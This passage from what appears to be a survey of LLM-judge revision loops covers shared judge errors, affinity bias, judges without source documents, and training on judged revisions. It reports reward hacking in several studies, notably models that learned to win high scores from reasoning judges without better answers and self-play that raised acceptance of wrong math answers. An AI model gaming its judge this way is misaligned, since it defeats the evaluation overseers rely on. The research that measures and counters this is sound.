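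The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Faulty questions may also add to the count of shared errors. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and the calculation will count it as a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility about a set of 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models tested were wrong. Faulty keys would also make errors look more alike as models improve.

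Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Shared errors can make such a judge too lenient, as an invented example shows. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 70%, with three wrong options per question. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 56% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on 2%. The judge would therefore mark 58% of the other model's answers as correct, 12 points too few. Now suppose both are wrong on 15% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those. They are both right on 65% and give the same wrong answer on 9%, so the judge marks 74% as correct, four points too many.

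On the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that grades against its own answers can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it got wrong. The underrating is more worrying for a revision loop, because the judge will treat a correction as a new mistake when its own answer is wrong.

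### Similarity beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap with a formula that allows for accuracy. It starts from an earlier measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies. Then

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

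This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Two models that are each 90% accurate have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.82. If the observed value is 0.91, $k$ is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so they share more than half of their errors.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. The measure that Goel and colleagues propose, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects both problems. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of a question, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ their average probabilities for the correct option, $N$ the number of questions, and $n_x$ the number of options in question $x$. CAPA uses the formula for $k$ with these two quantities in place of the old ones:

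$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac1N\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac1N\sum_x\frac{1}{n_x-1}$$

The first is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The second is the chance of agreement between two unrelated models of equal accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

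They then had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks are partly deserved, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be good. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

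The paper calls this affinity bias and compares it to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A judge can produce the same result without such a preference, because if it would give the same wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct regardless of its source.

Goel and colleagues found that among 130 open models, the more accurate ones also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. They acknowledge that these findings are correlational. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The questions were also multiple choice, which gives models few ways to be wrong, so essays could show less overlap.

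### Judges that disagree with people in the same way

Scores for open-ended work are closer to what a revision loop uses. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The difference between a model's rating and a person's is the judge-only part $B$. For two typical models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

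Newer judges still share errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built on riddles from many communities, individual judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether different kinds of judges make different errors. It compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used material that people had already rated, including learners' essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

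For each of seven sets with graded scales, the test used the 12 wrong ratings in which a decision model was most confident. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The expected figures are high because they allow for general habits, such as a tendency to give low marks.

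In all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. But an error here means a difference from the average human rating, and the raters often disagreed. In the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters were split. The judges also used rubrics written by the researchers, which may have left out conventions that the raters knew. On the learners' essays, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. A revision that raised an essay to those levels by human standards would therefore gain little in these judges' scores.

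*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models label whether one sentence follows from another. In one of three datasets, all 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. According to the paper, differences in difficulty between items can also cause this clustering, so it doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw.

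Some results suggest much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, was strict about programming and often treated optional conditions as requirements. But errors with this little overlap can still be correlated. If two judges each erred on 10% of items independently, they would share about 5% of all the items that either got wrong. An overlap of 16% by that measure would be about three times the chance level.

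Switching to a judge from another provider may therefore help on some tasks, but it is not guaranteed to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

### Judges that don't see the source

A blind spot can also come from the prompt. If the judge doesn't receive the document a text is based on, it can't compare the two, however capable it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer says that the available passages don't give a cost. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it noticed that the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

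They tested this on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did far better with the document than the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, did without it, although Claude costs 10 to 17 times as much.

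The judge wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that it missed roughly 40% of unsupported claims without the document and a little under 30% with it. The document therefore reduced the rate of false alarms more than the rate of misses, but a judge without it has a high risk of both errors.

Checking the same information again can still turn up mistakes, but more thought won't reveal what an unseen passage contains. The judge's general knowledge can fill some gaps, but it won't show that a plausible sentence contradicts a particular document.

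Kumar and colleagues also had small open models revise their own answers using reports from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Automatic checks determined whether the revised answers were correct, so errors that both the judge and the reviser missed could not inflate the results. The table shows the percentage correct after one revision.

| Feedback to the reviser | Requirements met in writing tasks | Factual questions | School mathematics |
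|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A report of the actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the writing tasks, the uninformed judge's feedback led the reviser to fix 90 requirements and break 331 it had already met. With only an instruction to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The reviser had the full instructions in both cases, so it made its answers worse by following a judge that lacked them. In a three-round test, the share of requirements met fell each round, from 85% at the start to 68% at the end.

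The writing and mathematics tests were extreme, because the uninformed judge didn't see the task at all. On the factual questions, it saw the question and lacked only the source. The loss was smaller, and a plain instruction to revise caused about as large a loss. A later run on 300 writing tasks was more realistic. The judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as can happen when a developer puts them in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

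Seeing the material didn't always make the judge's feedback reliable. When Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the mathematics problems, its comments led the reviser to fix 23 solutions and break 29. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, improved the results on all three tasks.

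## Training a model on judged revisions

When the judge approves a bad revision, one text gets worse. If a developer trains a model on such revisions, the model can repeat their faults in answers that never go through a revision loop.

The simpler way to train on the loop's output is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the revisions as examples to imitate, as Scheurer and colleagues did with their Reddit summaries. For a prompt $x$ and a revision $y$, training lowers

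$$-\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the revision. The model learns to write the revised version at the first attempt.

The other way is to train on the judge's verdicts. They can feed a reward model and then reinforcement learning, as human judgements do in RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs. If the judge preferred text $y_w$ to text $y_l$, DPO lowers

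$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Neither formula includes why a text won, so training passes any consistent bias in the judge on to the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a plain or an ornate version of an answer, the two are equally good, and the judge picks the ornate one 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on the winners produces a model that writes ornately about 60% of the time. DPO can shift the model much further toward ornate writing. Its loss on these pairs is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of ornate writing equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. At that point,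 the model writes ornately 69% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 98% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic used both ways of training in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that handles harmful requests well, but without collecting human labels of which answers are harmful. They replaced those labels with 16 short principles, which they call a constitution. The first stage trains on revisions:

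1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The program draws one of the principles at random, and the same model critiques its answer in the light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer with the critique in view.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions, with a new draw each time.
5. A pretrained model, which has had no training as an assistant, learns from all four revisions. The training data also include ordinary helpful answers, so that the model stays useful.

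For example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app for it. The critique calls this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and the revision advises against it. Bai and colleagues ran the process on about 183,000 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model.

The second stage trains the model on a feedback model's judgments. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and the feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which better fits a randomly drawn principle. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. This worked much better than recording only the winner, probably because the probabilities were fairly accurate. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it gave one option a probability close to 100% every time, and training on those labels led to more extreme responses.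 Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60% in this case.

A preference model then learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. All the helpfulness labels therefore still came from people.

### Scores for the revisions and votes for the models

To see whether the revisions helped, Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and all four revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. These preference models hadn't guided the revisions, so this is a better test than scoring the revisions with the same model that gave the feedback.

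Preference-model scores only estimate human preferences, and Bai and colleagues warn that they become less well calibrated at high values, where they are a less reliable guide to the chance that a person would prefer the text. The later revisions have the highest harmlessness scores, so their gains are the least certain. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and further improvement was harder to see.

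In one printed example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against it and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this answer as perfect, but the reviser still changes a few words. The third critique is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does, and the next version adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggests that a child is asking.

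Bai and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with direct revisions. Small models got higher harmlessness scores with critiques. For large models, the paper's text reports no noticeable difference, while a figure caption describes critiques as always slightly better. The largest model's critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticism. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

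Crowd workers later held conversations in which two models answered every message, and chose the better response each time. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. They judged the model trained only on revisions to be less harmful than a model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and less helpful than both. After the second stage, the model was less harmful than all three, so the workers' votes support the whole procedure more clearly than training on revisions alone.

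The comparison with human labels also has a flaw. Bai and colleagues told the workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded the question. The rival model was trained on labels from an earlier period, when workers were asked only to choose the more harmless response and probably rewarded evasion. This difference in instructions may partly explain why the rival model lost. The workers also never compared a revision with its draft, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the rise in the harmlessness score people would have noticed.

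Models overtrained in the second stage became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. One such phrase may well improve an answer, but maximising a reward does not discourage a model from overusing it.

### Models that reward themselves

Constitutional AI relied on human feedback for helpfulness. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues removed more of the human input with self-rewarding models. Such a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains by DPO on preference pairs built from those scores. The new model then repeats the process.

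Two other groups have since rerun the method, and neither found much gain. Both used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a model judge to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model and adjusts the win rate for length. In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) started with a model whose win rate was 17.9%. It rose to 19.3% after one round and fell to 18.2% after two. They suggest that answers to the same prompt are usually too similar for the model to tell which is better. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from 52.4% and ended at 51.3%. However, both groups were presenting rival methods, and Ou and colleagues left out the original method's initial fine-tuning because it uses outside data.

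SERL, their own method, also trains the judge. The model compares its answers in pairs, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge gets +1 for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for each that doesn't. SERL raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 59.9%, and GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to those of the self-rewarding model 59.5% of the time.

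Outside judges measured those gains, so the model did more than learn to score well under its own judging. But the judge's reward measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always picked the more ornate answer would never contradict its own ranking, so it would get the maximum reward and this training would not correct it. SERL guards against one such bias, a preference for longer answers, by counting only comparisons between answers within 20% of each other's length and giving shorter winners more credit.

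### Training on accepted revisions

*Refine-n-Judge* goes back to using revisions as training examples. For each prompt, it uses the last revision that the model accepts within ten rounds. GPT-4 preferred models trained on these revisions to the same models trained on the original answers 70% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for Llama 3.3 70B.

GPT-4 also chose the revised answers over the best of ten fresh answers in 98.4% of cases, even though the loop ran for only 3.4 rounds on average. This is hard to reconcile with Saunders and colleagues' finding that choosing among fresh summaries was competitive with revising. The models differ, and revision may have worked far better here. But a nearly unanimous result could also mean that revised answers share some trait, such as fuller detail, that GPT-4 favours whether or not readers want it. Only one task in this set had a definite check,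 which was whether an acronym was correct. On that task, the loop scored 81.2% and a single attempt scored 74.8%.

Zeng and colleagues trained a model to become a better reviser. Their starting point was that fine-tuned small models often made their answers worse when told to improve them. In the first step, the model learns to write the preferred answer in two situations, once from the prompt alone and once with a worse answer in view:

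$$-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\log\pi(y_w\mid x, y_l, z)$$

where $z$ is the instruction to refine. Preference training on similar pairs follows. The model then writes an answer and three successive revisions for thousands of new prompts, a reward model scores all four, and the scores provide pairs for another round of training.

The table compares the model after the first step with the model after two of these rounds. In each cell, the first number is for the initial answer and the second is for the answer after three revisions. The results in the first two rows come from model judges, and those in the last two come from checking answers against an answer key.

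| Measure | After the first step | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.9% → 20.0% | 45.0% → 62.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions | 16.5% → 18.0% | 38.0% → 50.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.3% → 70.9% | 71.9% → 73.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 32.8% → 45.5% | 48.7% → 50.1% |

With revision, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 tripled and passed GPT-4o's, but its accuracy on the two mathematics tests rose by only 2.7 and 4.6 points. The training prompts weren't mainly about mathematics, so the smaller gains there don't prove reward hacking. However, model judges scored all the tests that showed large gains.

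Critiques didn't help here either. The reward model's scores rose less when the model wrote an evaluation of its answer before each rewrite than when it rewrote the answer directly. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak evaluations.

### Correcting the training examples

Human examples have faults too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what to do when people make mistakes both in the examples they write and in the comparisons they make. Their method, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the examples:

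1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't see, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Have a supervisor compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace the examples that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, and train a new model from scratch on the result.

The reviser here proposes replacements for answers in the dataset. It is never given the answer it may replace, so each proposal is a fresh sample, as defined earlier.

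Ye and colleagues first used small models as unreliable supervisors of larger ones. They scored the mathematics against an answer key, the database queries by running them, and the answers to general instructions with GPT-4o as the judge. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, while DPO improved little or not at all on the starting model and sometimes made it worse. DPO learned the supervisor's errors when $\beta$ was small, and when $\beta$ was large it kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes in the original examples. Similarly, in the invented case of ornate writing, fine-tuning reproduces the judge's bias at roughly its original strength, and DPO with a small $\beta$ magnifies it.

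The paper argues that the examples will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. That holds only if the new answers are about as good as the old ones. Suppose that in 1,000 examples, the new answers would correct 120 errors and introduce 120. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time accepts 72 of the corrections and 48 of the new errors, for a net gain of 24 correct answers. If the new answers would correct 100 errors and introduce 200, the same supervisor accepts 60 corrections and 80 new errors, and the dataset gets worse. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples without comparing the old and new answers, so the comparisons do matter in practice.

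They then repeated the experiment under time pressure, giving workers one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. For more than 20% of the questions in each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better.

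Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. The pattern resembled the simulations in which the examples were unreliable but the comparisons were sound, so the workers probably found it easy to choose between answers even in a hurry. Because GPT-4o measured the improvement, not people, the experiment shows only that hurried human choices can improve a model by a model judge's standard. That is a weaker result than improvement by a careful reader's standard.

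### Training against a judge that reasons

Newer judges often reason at length before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them safer to train against. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for human raters and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce its scores as judges. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that gave a higher reward the closer their score was to the large model's.

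Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three other models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tracked how both the small judge and the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, most of the trained models reached the small judge's top score of 9, but the reference judge's score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. With the main reasoning judges, both scores rose to a high level.

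Agreement measured before training poorly predicted which judges would remain reliable. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
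| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge's reasoning first | 89.3 | High |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but failed, while the 4B judge had the lowest and apparently succeeded. The researchers had measured agreement on ordinary answers, before any model was trained to score well with the judge.

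The apparent success was also reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had consistently learned to get high scores from judges without answering better. The reference judge kept giving high scores even after they rewrote its instructions to target the problem. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard was 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Its win rate on hard technical prompts was 39.1%, and the two Qwen models trained in the same way did not do as well on the benchmark. But another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the much stronger o3.

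The reference judge probably failed to detect the problem because the small reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning. They likely picked up its weaknesses too, so a model that exploited them could also exploit the reference judge. That doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 failed to detect it, since GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b but played no part in the training. In the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, a larger model also took the place of human raters, and the falling scores it gave revealed the problem. Here the reference score rose, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

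### Self-play without a reference answer

Researchers can measure such a gap exactly in mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judge them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the cycle once. A program checked the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against a key that neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

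The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The divergence therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from DPO itself.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is then

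$$(1-a)f - a\,m$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.51. Training raised $f$ above 0.9 and the gap to 0.74. The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, so a judge that accepts everything does little harm to a model that is nearly always right.

Accuracy was so low only because Zhou made the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap therefore applies to a model working near the limit of its ability. Many writing tasks may be closer to that case, since an essay can nearly always be improved.

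The wrong answers also became more acceptable to judges that had no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three judges to agree helped somewhat, although the last figure comes from the mildest of three runs, and the average across the three was 65%. Using the three judges together as the reward didn't prevent the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

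Reward hacking occurred in some training runs but not others. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise. One run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

The judge, Qwen3-4B, could solve 93% of these problems when it was allowed to reason, so its weakness was not a lack of mathematical ability. When told to recompute the answer before judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. A version that solved each problem without seeing the answer also worked as a reward, and accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the test. This remedy requires a judge that can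 solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly. Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit itself in advance when judging an essay or a summary.

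## Ways to keep revision tied to human judgement

An essay or a summary has no single correct answer that a judge can work out in advance, so the judge has to be corrected in some other way. Hiding the loop's earlier conversation from the judge removes one cause of inflated scores, and users can point out errors that both models missed. The other remedies, described below, are to give the judge tools, train it on critiques written by people, add more judges, or have people audit the results.

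### Critiques backed by tools

A search engine or a test suite may catch errors that the judge and the reviser both miss. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this loop in *CRITIC*. The model drafts an answer to a factual question, searches the web to check it, and writes a critique using the results. It then revises the answer, for up to three rounds, and stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row. For mathematics, the model writes a program, and a code interpreter replaces the search engine.

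The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The first three tasks are factual questions and the last two are mathematics.

| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

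Search produced most of the gain on the factual questions, while most of the gain in mathematics came without the interpreter. But the first answers to the factual questions are a weak baseline because they were written without search. A rival method that searched while writing its first answer scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, almost as high as CRITIC. On the other two question sets, it did no better than answering from memory, so there search was more useful for checking a draft than for writing one.

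A newer test supports tool-based feedback more strongly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming tasks. Generating many programs and using the real tests to choose among them solved 86.7% of the tasks, while revising after each failed test solved all of them. But the reviser also saw the expected output for each failed test, and its final program was scored on the same tests. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the program works in cases the tests don't cover.

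A tool helps only with flaws it can detect. Li and Shi added reports from a linter, which checks the form of code without running it, and these did not help with bugs that appear only when the program runs. For slides, they measured the position of every element on the page. Feedback from these measurements removed 73% of the layout defects, while feedback from a model given a screenshot made the slides worse. The screenshot cuts off anything that runs over the edge, so the model can't detect it. As a judge, a model given screenshots rated 14 of 15 academic figures perfect, although only 3 were free of measured defects.

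Li and Shi acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people prefer the repaired slides. A reviser can remove overlaps by deleting content, which would improve the defect count but might not please readers.

Feedback from using a product isn't always more helpful than feedback from reading its code. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), a model called Inkling built websites on which a computer-using agent could complete 81% of its tasks. Revising with a critique of the code raised this to 86%, as did revising with a critique from an agent that had used the site. Human feedback raised it to only 83%. There were fewer than 40 websites, so these differences may be noise. People may also have asked for improvements that task completion doesn't measure.

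The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such tools leave unchecked: claims that nobody can put in a form the tool accepts, searches that miss the relevant evidence, and code that the tests don't reach. For summaries and reports, the source document is the closest equivalent to a test suite. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

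On news articles, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the source, presumably because the judge treated every difference from the reference as an error, even though good summaries can differ in many ways.

### Judges trained on people's critiques

Tools can't check whether a paragraph is dull or a reply is cold. A judge has to learn qualities like these from people, but most training data for judges consists only of verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that verdicts alone teach too little, because a judge can pick the right text by luck or for a bad reason.

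In the paper's example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly picks the first, but its critique praises the first answer's structure and describes both answers as factually correct. The human critique identifies historical errors in the second. A reviser that followed the judge's critique would reorganise the second answer and leave the errors in.

Wang and colleagues compared model judges' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. These figures probably overstate somewhat how often this happens, since a critique also counts as flawed if it names a real problem that the person overlooked.

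They therefore trained a judge by rewarding its critique as well as its verdict. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique's main points match the human critique's closely enough. The measure of this match has to penalise extra points as well as missing ones, because rewarding only the share of human points covered led to reward hacking. Only part of the data had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest.

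On seven tests of preference judgements, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but that isn't the average of its seven scores.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use the human critiques to learn a checklist. From 12,000 of them, a model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model marks each point as matched ($m$), missing ($u$) or incorrect ($e$), and the critique scores

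$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, which makes sense in a revision loop because a false criticism can damage a good draft. As in the earlier method, the score counts only if the verdict is right.

With Qwen3-4B as the judge, average accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for training on verdicts alone. When Li and colleagues reran the method of Wang and colleagues, it scored 0.3 points higher than verdicts alone on one model and 0.2 points lower on another. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so this isn't a neutral replication, but it suggests that the benefit of critiques depends heavily on how they are used in training. Their best judge reached 65% on a test of writing quality. The reward model trained on writers' edits reached 73%,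 but on a different test.

### Using edits to test a critique

Both groups also tested whether using a critique to revise an answer improves it. For a revision loop, this is a better test than whether the critique resembles a human's, because a nitpick may sound human but not help improve the answer.

Wang and colleagues took two answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and had two versions of their judge criticise them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, with instructions to change only what the critiques called for. The original answers and the editor were the same for both judges, so any difference between the new answers came from the critiques.

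| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Edited, judge trained on verdicts only | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Edited, judge trained on human critiques too | 68.4% | 87.2% |
| Best of eight answers, no editing | 67.6% | 86.0% |

With the better critiques, the editor fixed answers to eight more of the 164 programming problems. But editing barely beat choosing the best of eight answers (the last row uses the judge trained on human critiques), even though the editor was a far stronger model than the one that wrote the answers. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with two open models as editors, and their judge's critiques led to larger gains than rival judges' critiques did.

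Neither set of results includes revisions the same editor made without a critique, so they can be used to compare critiques but not to measure how much any critique adds. No person compared the edited texts. For open-ended questions, other models scored the answers, which brings back the problem the training was meant to solve.

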